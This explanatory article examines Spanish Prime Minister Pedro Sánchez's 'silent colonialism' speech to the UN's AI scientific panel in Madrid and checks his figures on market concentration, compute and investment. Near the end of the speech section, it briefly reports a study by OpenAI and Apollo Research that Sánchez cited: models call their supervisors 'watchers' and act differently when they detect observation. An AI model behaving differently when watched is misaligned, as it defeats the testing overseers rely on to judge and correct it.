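# Pedro Sánchez's "silent colonialism" speech to the UN scientific panel on AI

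## The Madrid meeting and what Sánchez said

On 22 April 2026 Pedro Sánchez, the Prime Minister of Spain, opened a meeting of the United Nations' new scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI). The panel met in Madrid, in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of the Spanish parliament. In a speech of roughly 2,000 words, Sánchez argued that a handful of companies, all from one country, set the course of AI. He called this an oligarchy, spoke of a "silent colonialism" that reaches Europe too, and asked for common rules made through the United Nations. He supported his argument with market figures, industrial history and, at the end, a study of how AI models behave when they detect that people are watching them.

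### The Panel

Sánchez was addressing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI but make no rules. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body to recommend ways of governing AI. One of its recommendations was a scientific panel that would supply impartial knowledge about the technology, according to *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. In September 2024, the UN's member states promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact. They spent part of the following year negotiating its form, with Spain and Costa Rica leading the talks as co-facilitators. The General Assembly established the Panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution A/RES/79/325, according to the United Nations' *Panel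 y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), the meeting of governments and others to which the Panel reports.

Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* compared the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses research on global warming. The comparison fits the mandate fairly well, because the Panel has to produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, as Lennon and Mohamed explained in *Putting humans at the centre*, written for the UN's news service before the Madrid meeting. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres called the mandate "intentionally broad", covering both the most advanced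 systems and the effects that AI already has on societies and economies. He also told the members that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN. The members therefore have no power to write the common rules Sánchez asked for, but they can supply evidence on which governments might agree.

One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other, Maria Ressa, is a journalist from the Philippines who co-founded the news site Rappler and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to IE University, a private university that gave a dinner for the members in Madrid. Most members are academics. The United States, China and Germany each have two members,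 and no other country has more than one. Spain's member is Román Orús, a physicist who co-founded the company Multiverse Computing.

Sánchez spoke against the power of a few American companies to a panel that includes employees of at least four large American technology groups. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce.

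Accounts of how the Panel began conflict, mostly because they conflate separate events. The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. IE University dates the Panel's creation to February 2026. The members then met online on 3 March 2026. The UN's press office called that session the "virtual first meeting", but UN News' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026) called it the "inaugural meeting", and a Philippine newspaper that printed Guterres' remarks as *AI panel races against time* (2026) placed it in New York. The members first met in person in Madrid, from 22 to 24 April. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July.

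Spain hosted the Panel's first meeting because Sánchez had offered to do so when he spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York. *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by La Moncloa, the Prime Minister's office, covers the launch. The offer suited a government that had helped negotiate the Panel's creation and wants to be known for regulating AI. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, announced the dates on 9 April at an event held by the Spanish agency that supervises AI. According to *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026), by the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, he presented the meeting as another sign of Spain's vocation to be a pioneer.

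### Who spoke before him

Sánchez spoke in the Sala Constitucional, one of the principal rooms of the Congress. Francina Armengol, the Speaker, took part, and Guterres joined by video link. López and the foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, also attended. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), the government's press summary, lists these names but no running order.

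Several people had already spoken when Sánchez began, and he kept referring back to them. He seems to have picked up "silent colonialism", the phrase that made his speech notable, in the room. In the official Spanish transcript, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión* (2026), he says "efectivamente, ese colonialismo silencioso se está produciendo" ("indeed, that silent colonialism is happening") in all parts of the world, including Europe. Spanish speakers use "efectivamente" to confirm a point someone else has made, and "ese" ("that") refers to something the audience already knows, yet nothing earlier in his own speech mentions colonialism. The government's English version, *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain* (2026), translates "efectivamente" as "In effect", which means something like "in practice" and doesn't convey agreement,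 so a reader of the English alone would have little reason to suspect that the phrase was not his.

The origin of the phrase "silent colonialism" is not established, and the transcript gives no name. It may have come from "el representante de la Universidad de Santiago de Compostela", whom Sánchez mentions one sentence earlier and credits with having spoken about the European Union's small share of the world's computing power. A remark about colonialism would have fit with that figure. But this is a guess based on the order of two sentences, and Armengol or any of the experts could equally have said it.

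The man from Santiago is also unnamed in the transcript. He could be Senén Barro, who was rector of the university from 2002 to 2010 and is now scientific director of CiTIUS, a research centre for intelligent technologies. According to CiTIUS, Barro also chairs the advisory committee of the supervisory agency's new ideas laboratory. López announced the Madrid meeting at the laboratory's launch, so it is plausible that Barro was invited, but this does not show that he attended on 22 April.

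Sánchez credits "María" with a remark about social media having become a "failed state". The obvious candidate is Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel and campaigns for the integrity of information. But he could also mean María González Veracruz, Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, who had been in Valencia the day before on related UN business, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Encuentro de coordinación con la responsable del Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026). The wording doesn't show which of them he meant, because either may have been repeating a phrase Sánchez had used himself. In February 2026 he said in a video that digital platforms had become a kind of Wild West, "un Estado fallido", according to ZOL FM's *Sánchez anuncia cinco medidas contra redes sociales*.

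### The argument from start to finish

After the thanks, Sánchez said that the meeting strengthened a multilateral system under attack, in a field where all nations should take part as equals. He regretted that the meeting would probably not lead the television news.

Sánchez's main argument starts from the fact that AI can save lives in hospitals and end them in war, so it is fair to ask who decides its course. He said a small group of companies does, rather than societies, parliaments, elected governments or the market. As evidence, he said that five companies hold almost 60% of the world market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request). He added that all five come from the same country, which has 74% of the world's AI compute, while the European Union has 5%.

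Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training builds a model's abilities from very large amounts of data. Running the model means using it to answer users, and each answer also takes some compute. A country with little compute of its own can still use AI, but it has to rent the capacity or buy the finished service from someone who has it. That dependence connects the chips to Sánchez's next point.

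Sánchez then spoke of silent colonialism. He said that power is concentrating, rather than capacity, "because technology is power", and that the world is watching the construction of an oligarchy (rule by a few) that serves only its own interests. He said private investment in AI in the United States came to 286 billion dollars in 2025, equal to 17% of Spain's gross domestic product, 14 times Europe's investment and 23 times China's. He asked how much of that money went to "seguridad", a Spanish word that covers both safety and security. He gave no number but was convinced that the amount was tiny. He therefore concluded that all nations need an equal place in the debate and that the United Nations should host it.

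Sánchez then said that the belief that technology brings social progress by itself is a half-truth, because people build that progress. The steam engine drove the industrial revolution, he said, but also brought exploitation, inhuman working hours and child labour. Nuclear energy opened a new scientific era but devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Social media promised a more open and democratic society but turned into María's failed state. He said that society as a whole had turned the industrial revolution into well-being, and that governments and scientists had limited the use of nuclear energy. Public authorities, he argued, should now do the same for the digital world, working with companies, scholars and social organisations. "No technology is neutral", he added, and its effects depend on who controls it, how they regulate it and what they use it for.

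Sánchez turned to remedies in the second half of the speech. He doubted that moral progress had kept up with technical progress and called for "moral rearmament", a term that echoes the debate on defence spending. He said AI needs common rules for all, with shared principles, democratic responsibility and effective multilateralism. He presented the European Union's AI framework, agreed under the Spanish presidency, as the first of its kind, and said that even the makers of the most powerful models do not believe the market alone can govern AI. He described the Panel and the Global Dialogue as the most ambitious architecture yet for governing AI, which is generous given that the Panel only advises and the Dialogue is only a forum for meetings. He also mentioned the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which Spain and the UN have launched in Valencia so that governments and companies can define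 standards for ethical AI together.

Sánchez said that regulation alone would hardly be enough without the agreement of companies and the participation of science and society. A few minutes earlier, he had described some of those companies as an oligarchy that answers only to itself. The two statements can both be true, but he did not address why such companies would agree to anything. He said Spain's ambition is to contribute to a responsible and humanist AI, which he expressly distinguished from taking part in the AI race.

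Sánchez ended with a study by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. As he described it, the researchers found that advanced models call the humans who supervise them "watchers" in their internal reasoning, and that the models act differently when they are aware of being observed. Playing on the word, he said that "we" will not be watchers, looking on while the most powerful AI in history decides for itself when to obey the rules, but must be leading actors. He told the Panel's members that the future of the species depended on their work, and closed with "No pressure", said in English.

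### Transcript, translation and press summary

Even the Spanish transcript is not quite verbatim, since the State Secretariat for Communication edited it, but it keeps signs of live speech. In the sentence about Europe's compute, Sánchez starts with "ni siquiera" ("not even"), breaks off to credit the speaker from Santiago, and ends with "solamente el 5%" ("only 5%"). The English translation has "just 5%". In the press summary, the European Union "doesn't even account for 5%", a slightly different claim.

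The press summary changes the passage on colonialism more. La Moncloa quotes Sánchez as saying "Silent colonialism is taking place all over the world", dropping the words "indeed" and "that", which showed he was confirming another speaker's point. The summary also quotes him as saying that the United States "controls" 74% of the world's AI computing power. In the transcript, he says that "the same country" "concentrates" the compute, and he names the United States only afterwards, when he gives the investment figure. Listeners would have known which country he meant, so naming it changes little. The change of verb matters more, because a country can have data centres on its territory without controlling them.

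Some of the discrepancies look like simple errors. The summary dates Guterres's report on AI governance to 2014 instead of 2024, but the English summary is an unofficial translation, so the error may not be in the original. Sánchez also seems to date the Panel's creation a year too early, to 2024, along with the Global Digital Compact. Other discrepancies change the politics of what he said. The summary quotes him as crediting "unions and workers" with turning the industrial revolution into prosperity, which is more of a socialist leader's line than the one he delivered. In the transcript, he credits society as a whole and lists science, academia, unions, companies, the middle class, parliaments and governments.

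The summary also omits Sánchez's question about how much of the investment went to safety, and the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. It keeps the line he based on that study, but with "mere observers" in place of "watchers". Someone who read only the summary would see a somewhat sharper charge against the companies than the one he made, but would not learn that he had cited any research on how the models behave.

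## The claim that five companies hold almost 60% of the market

To show that a handful of companies steer AI, Sánchez said that five firms "concentran casi el 60%" ("hold almost 60%") of the world market for generative AI. By the end of the clause, he had dropped the "almost". He didn't name the firms, the year or a source. The English version has "60% controlled by just five companies", but the translator added "controlled", since the Spanish has no verb at that point.

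### Where the number might come from

The figure has no traceable source. Two months earlier, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Sánchez warned of an extreme concentration of power but gave no number (*Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el Plenario*, 2026). Data on market shares in AI is hard to find, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* acknowledged in June 2026.

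Some published estimates come fairly close to the claimed share. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, adds up the AI chips that large companies own. AI Agent Chooser's *AI Vendor Landscape Statistics 2026* (2026) credits a figure to the research firm IDC. MarketsandMarkets, which sells market research, gives ranges without stating a method in *Top Generative AI Companies*, *Top Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* and *Top AI Platform Companies*. In the table, AWS stands for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

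| Source | The five firms | Share of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The world's AI compute, end of 2025 | 71% |
| AI Agent Chooser, crediting IDC | Microsoft, Google, AWS, Salesforce, Oracle | Business spending on AI software, 2024 | 60% |
| MarketsandMarkets | Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, AWS | Generative AI | 45–50% |
| MarketsandMarkets | Microsoft, IBM, AWS, Google, Nvidia | All AI, 2024 | 42–48% |
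| MarketsandMarkets | Microsoft, Google, Oracle, AWS, IBM | AI platforms | 20–25% |

Every firm in the table is American, as Sánchez said his five were. Epoch AI's estimate for the start of 2024 is also close to his figure, with the same five companies holding about 60%. But the estimate measures ownership of compute rather than sales of generative AI. Sánchez mentioned compute later in the same sentence, so whoever drafted the speech could have confused the two. However, the share had risen to 71% by the end of 2025, and a speechwriter who wanted to show concentration had little reason to choose an older, lower number.

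The figure credited to IDC almost exactly matches Sánchez's, but it covers only software that businesses buy, and the evidence for it is a second-hand citation. The nearest estimate for generative AI, the market he named, is at least ten percentage points below his. His figure may be too high, but that estimate is a range given without a method, so it isn't enough to be sure.

### What a market share measures

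A firm's market share is its sales divided by total sales in the market, so it depends on which firms count as being in the market. Competition authorities usually decide this by asking whether enough customers would switch to another product if the price rose by 5 or 10%. If they would, both products belong to the same market. "Generative AI" does badly on this test because it includes products that can't replace each other, such as Nvidia's chips and ChatGPT subscriptions.

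The layers also differ so much in size that including or excluding one changes the answer completely. IoT Analytics' *The leading generative AI companies* valued the generative AI market at 25.6 billion dollars in 2024, and the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, at 125 billion. Nvidia held 92% of the processor market. That gives Nvidia alone about 76% of the two markets combined, but very little if chips are excluded.

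In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Rishabh and Shreeti describe AI as a supply chain with at least five layers rather than a single market. Bedia, Arnal and Rigau (2026) take a similar view in *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general*, a study for a foundation linked to Sánchez's Socialist party. They argue that market shares alone cannot explain the concentration. In their account, access to compute makes for better models, better models attract users, and the revenue from those users pays for more compute, so a firm that is ahead in one layer can get ahead in the next.

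People can also measure the same market differently. The OECD brief cites a 74% share for the three major cloud providers in 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google, presumably the same three, 61% in the third quarter of that year.

### Why 60% says little on its own

The number Sánchez gave is what economists call a five-firm share, the percentage of a market's sales, or of some other stated measure, that its five largest firms hold together. It doesn't show how the five split that percentage. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) reflects that split by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a large firm adds far more to it than several small ones with the same total share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000.

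Five firms with 12% each add 5 × 12² = 720 points. One firm with 44% and four with 4% each add 44² + 4 × 4² = 2,000 points, although both groups hold 60% of their market. If 40 firms with 1% each make up the rest, the totals are 760 and 2,040. If one firm has nearly all of the 60%, the group's contribution approaches 3,600.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated, and American authorities call the range from 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated. Under its 2004 guidelines, the European Commission expects a merger to do little harm in a market below 1,000 points, and is likely to look closely at one that adds 150 points or more in a market above 2,000. These thresholds are for screening mergers, and a high score is not a finding of wrongdoing. A market where five companies hold 60% could score low enough that neither authority would worry about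 it, or high enough that both would watch it.

In cloud services, for example, the top five providers in Synergy's data had 29, 20, 13, 4 and 3% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, and 26, 19, 16, 4 and 4% a year later. The total was 69% both times, but the five firms' contribution to the HHI fell from 1,435 to 1,325 because Amazon lost three points and Google gained three.

### The shares, layer by layer

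Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia's 92% share of data-centre GPUs in 2024 alone adds 8,464 points to the HHI, so the five-company claim understates the concentration here. The 92% excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which compete with Nvidia's. Even so, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and that the five American companies at the top of the table above provided around half of the revenue from Nvidia's flagship AI chips in 2023–2025.

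Sales of cloud services reached 168 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, as Haranas reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) from Synergy's data. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had 3%, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 2%. With the smaller firms included, the HHI is roughly 1,350, which is moderately concentrated by the American standard. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure that businesses rent, whether or not they use it for AI.

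There is less evidence for AI models sold to businesses. According to New Space Economy, an online publication, Anthropic had the largest share of business spending on language models in June 2026. Shares are hard to measure partly because many companies use models through a cloud provider. IoT Analytics ranked Microsoft and Amazon highest in a market it defined as models and the platforms that manage them, although OpenAI and Anthropic develop many of the models those platforms offer.

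More exact figures are available for Mexico. El Cronista, citing the Clara AI Report 2026, reported that OpenAI received 74.97% of companies' spending on AI tools there, followed by Anthropic with 7.66%, the coding tool Cursor with 7.55%, the image generator Midjourney with 3.27% and the note-taking service Fireflies with 1.81%. The five-firm share is 95% and the HHI is about 5,750, nearly all of it from OpenAI. In Mexico, Sánchez's "five companies" would be one company with most of the spending and four with small shares, though one country's spending is a poor guide to the world's.

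OpenAI also leads among consumer chatbots, but estimates of its lead vary widely. Threevector reported figures from the app analysts Sensor Tower that put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the market for AI assistants in 2026, below half for the first time. Another firm, Graphite, put it above 81% in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Graphite counted website and app sessions on only six services, so its total leaves out smaller rivals, and someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times. Even a 46.4% share adds more than 2,150 HHI points, so the disagreement matters less for concentration than the gap between the estimates suggests.

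### All from the same country

Sánchez was probably right that the leading firms by revenue are American, but the claim is weaker on other measures. China's Alibaba is fifth in cloud services. A graphic by Gispert (2026) in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* shows the five most-used generative AI websites with 91.5% of the market, and one of the five is China's DeepSeek. The same graphic shows China with 60% of the organisations active in generative AI and the United States with 11%, though this count gives a start-up the same weight as Google.

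Chinese models with open weights are a bigger problem for the claim. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training. When a developer publishes them, any company can download the model, adapt it and run it on its own or rented servers, often without paying the developer. A free model brings in no sales, so it counts as zero in a market share based on revenue, however many people use it.

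In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies that use such models. The committees had begun the work in April (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb told them that it runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer. Airbnb's Qwen models run on servers in the United States, so what it spends on running them goes to whoever supplies the servers.

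Cursor is an even clearer case. Its maker built Composer 2, the main model sold under the Cursor name, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. In the Mexican figures above, Cursor's 7.55% counts as spending on an American product.

The extent of this use is harder to measure. The chairs put Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading repository for open models over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44% and the United States 28% for popular new models on the repository Hugging Face in 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one copy can serve millions of customers while another may never run.

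DoorDash gave the committees figures that were closer to actual use. It had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least 5,000 dollars each in computing and operating costs. One of them was part of a larger system and could take six months to replace, but DoorDash could drop most of the others almost immediately. It therefore used Chinese technology without depending on it much.

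The chairs have a reason to stress how far these models have spread, because they want Washington to keep them out of federal contract work and to pay for an American alternative. But the details about Airbnb and DoorDash come from the companies themselves. The chairs also believe that Chinese developers copied much of their progress from American models by harvesting their answers. If so, American research contributed more to the Chinese models than their labels show. Even so, the companies now running the Chinese models do not need to buy a model from any of Sánchez's five.

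### "Not even the market"

Sánchez cited the five companies' market share to argue that "not even the market" decides the course of AI, then added that what we are seeing is not a market at all. That second claim would be more convincing if the leading firms could keep prices high and rivals out, but the leading developers of AI models have had trouble doing either.

The OECD economists adjusted the price of using language models for quality, so that a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. By this measure, prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. The number of developers with a model that offered the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years, including newcomers from the United States and China. A model typically kept that position for only a few months.

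Leadership has changed quickly too. Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a market in September 2023 in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed it. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "red alert" after Google relaunched its Gemini chatbot, according to Ara's *Competition snatches "hegemony" from ChatGPT in artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI changed its plans because customers might leave, which is a sign of competition. The think tank cep goes further, arguing in *Competition in Generative AI* that positions can reverse several times during a single antitrust investigation of three to five years.

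The companies compete, but the OECD economists still call the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it. They add that falling prices per unit of text need not make AI cheaper to use, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, process far more text. Customers who can switch between chatbots have some influence on price and quality, but much less on which systems the companies build or how carefully they test them. If this is what Sánchez meant by the course of AI, his case is stronger than it would be on the price data alone.

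His case is also stronger for the cloud services and chips that AI models depend on. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for compute, according to Epoch AI. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, found in *The real winners of the AI Race* that nine of the start-ups it examined sell their models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A new developer can overtake OpenAI within a year and still rent its servers from the same three companies, which buy many of their chips from Nvidia.

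## The claims about computing power and investment

Sánchez's remaining figures concern those rented servers and the money that pays for them. He said the United States has 74% of the world's AI compute and the European Union 5%, then compared $286 billion of American private investment in AI with Spain's gross domestic product (GDP) and with investment in Europe and China. These figures are much easier to trace than the market share, and most match a published source, but it is less clear that the sources measured what he thought they did.

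### Where the 74% and the 5% come from

The best match for Sánchez's figures is a US central bank note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), which put the United States at 74% of the world's high-end AI compute, China at 14% and the EU at 4.8%. Haag wrote of the United States "controlling" its share, and La Moncloa's press summary uses the same verb, although the transcript does not. This suggests that the note may have been the source, but Sánchez named none, and his speechwriters could have found the figures in another text that took them from Haag.

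Haag's figures come from a list of AI supercomputers (large groups of AI chips working together on one site) that Epoch AI maintained. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the list and reports that the United States had about 75% of its total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. It puts the EU's total performance at 56 quintillion operations a second, against 910 quintillion for the United States. If the American figure is 75% of the world's, the EU's is about 4.6%.

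The numbers so far agree, but the table behind Haag's chart, in the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025), gives the United States a share lower than 74%. For July 2025, it lists the United States at 1,120 quintillion operations a second, out of about 1,750 quintillion for all countries. That is 64%, with China at about 20%. Haag may have calculated the shares in the text from a different version of the list, or with a different measure of speed.

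The comparison between China and the United States depends on how speed is measured. AI chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they are faster with fewer bits. When Pilz and colleagues counted 16-bit operations, China's machines had 21% of the American total. They also measured performance in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of an Nvidia H100 chip, using each machine's speed at the lowest precision its chips support. By that measure, China had 110,000 units, or 13% of the American total of 850,000. The EU's machines have about 6% of the American total by either measure. Sánchez's 5% for the EU is therefore fairly robust, while the 74% depends on choices he probably didn't know about.

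### How the researchers counted

Companies don't have to report their AI supercomputers for any complete public list, so Pilz and colleagues searched for them. They ran automated Google searches for terms like "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the machines mentioned in the resulting articles. According to Epoch AI, they also added machines from public rankings and from marketplaces that rent out chips. They then searched by hand for each machine's chips, owner, location and start date. Where they found no published performance figure, they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip. They included only machines with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time each machine started up.

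Sánchez's "74% of the world's capacity" is 74% of the computing capacity that the researchers could find, which they estimate is only 10–20% of the world's total. They estimated this share by comparing the capacity they found with estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers had made and sold.

The sample contains the machines that someone chose to announce, so it isn't random. If it were, its size would be more than enough to estimate a country's share. The researchers found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and they think they covered governments better than companies.

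One large machine can also change the result substantially. In March 2025, the leading machine, xAI's Colossus, supplied 22% of the American performance on the list. If the researchers had missed it, the American share would have been about 70% instead of 75%.

Pilz and colleagues still consider the country shares reliable, because they checked them against other data. They are less sure about China, whose share on their list rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell. They could not tell whether the change was real or an artefact of low coverage. Epoch AI has since retired the list in favour of newer databases.

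### Where a machine stands and who owns it

The list sorts machines by location. Chips in a Microsoft data centre in Europe count towards the EU's 5%, while chips that a Spanish company rents in Virginia count towards the American 74%. The EU figure therefore understates the compute that Europeans can use and probably overstates what they own. Pilz and colleagues also warn that many of the machines are available remotely through cloud services, and that some have owners headquartered in another country.

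Ownership is closer to Sánchez's complaint, which was about companies. By this measure, the American position is at least as strong. The five American companies from the previous section together own 71% of the world's AI compute, and that figure excludes all other American owners, including xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

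The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. American export controls restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China, and some buyers get around them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all China's compute. Adding it would raise China's share of ownership from 5% to perhaps 7 or 8%, which is still small.

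Measures that don't single out AI chips give a much smaller gap. Haag reports that the United States had about 4,049 data centres in 2024, the EU 2,250 and China 379. Yet China had 21 million servers to the United States' 33 million, so the number of data centres is a poor guide to computing power. Most servers lack the specialised chips that large AI models need, so Sánchez was right to use a figure for AI compute.

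Computing capacity can also go unused. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, partly because the companies running the data centres were struggling to stay in business.

### The 2026 estimates

Six months after the speech, Epoch AI published an estimate of where AI chips had ended up, based on customs records and data on domestic production. Its researchers found that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of the chips cross a border and leave a record. The estimate is better evidence for Sánchez's 74% than the list that figure probably came from, because it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a machine.

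The American share is also growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the United States' share of the compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their total performance, because it relies on weaker chips.

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion.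 Epoch AI projects that it will hold 141,000 by early 2028.

If 81,000 is 7% of Colossus 2, then Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents, more than the 850,000 that Pilz and colleagues found in the entire United States in March 2025. Their list was incomplete, but the comparison still shows how quickly compute figures go out of date. The 74% that Sánchez gave in April 2026 reflected the situation in mid-2025 at the latest. It remained accurate only because the American share had stayed about the same while the total grew enormously.

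One site can't establish a country's total computing power, and China could in principle make up for small data centres by building many of them, but its supply of chips is an obstacle. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China has plenty of electricity, and its share of the world's compute is a little higher when measured by power consumption, because less efficient chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts that share at around 11%. The *Compute Forecast* also assumes that Europe will have around 5% of the world's compute in 2031, so it doesn't project that Europe will catch up soon.

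### The 286 billion dollars

The investment figures almost certainly come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It puts private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at 285.9 billion dollars, 23 times China's. The Next Web (2026) reported the Chinese figure as 12.4 billion on 19 April, three days before the speech. Sánchez put the American sum at 14 times Europe's, which implies about 20 billion dollars for Europe.

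Private AI investment, the money private investors put into AI companies, appears to be counted by where the receiving company is located, since the report assigns 218 billion of the American total to California alone. A Japanese fund that buys a stake in a Californian start-up would add to the American figure. Sánchez first said that the country's private sector had invested the 286 billion. He then said that the money "se invirtieron en Estados Unidos" ("was invested in the United States"), which is safer because it leaves open where the investors were based.

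He also chose 2025, an unusual year in which private AI investment worldwide grew by 127.5% and a few American companies raised very large sums. Over a longer period the gap is much smaller. Federal Reserve data, taken from the 2025 edition of Stanford's report, show private investment of 471 billion dollars in the United States and 119 billion in China from 2013 to 2024, a ratio of about four to one. The EU and the United Kingdom together had about 78 billion, a sixth of the American total.

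These figures exclude government money, which matters a great deal for China. Haag cites research showing that venture capital funds run by Chinese local governments invested 912 billion dollars over a decade, of which roughly 184 billion went to nearly 10,000 AI-related firms. According to Quartz, Stanford's report says that its own figure of 12.4 billion dollars significantly understates China's total spending.

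American and European governments have spent far less. Stanford HAI counts about 20.4 billion dollars in AI-related contracts and grants in the United States from 2013 to 2024, and 3.7 billion in contracts in Europe, including 1.6 billion in the United Kingdom.

The table shows how adding public spending changes the ratios. The second row adds one average year of public spending to private investment for 2025. The last row uses OECD data on venture capital, which Haag also reports. In the last three rows, Europe means the EU and the United Kingdom. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

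| What it counts | US | China | Europe | US to China | US to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 286 | 12 | 20 | 23 | 14 |
| The same, plus a year of public money | 288 | 31 | 21 | 9 | 14 |
| Private investment, 2013–2024 | 471 | 119 | 78 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, plus public money | 491 | 303 | 82 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Venture capital in AI start-ups, 2012–2024 | 598 | 276 | 112 | 2.2 | 5 |

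The rows with public money are rough because "AI-related" is loosely defined, the Chinese funds' decade may not match the other periods exactly, and some of their money may already be in the private figures, since state funds and private investors often back the same company. Haag adds that local corruption could lead the funds to invest badly, in which case a dollar from them would buy less progress than a dollar from a Californian investor. Even so, the 23 to 1 that Sánchez cited is close to the largest ratio anyone could get from these data, and a fair comparison for 2025 is probably nearer to 10 to 1.

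Counting public money barely changes his figure for Europe, however, because there has been so little of it. Europe's position improves only over the longer period, because the American boom is so recent.

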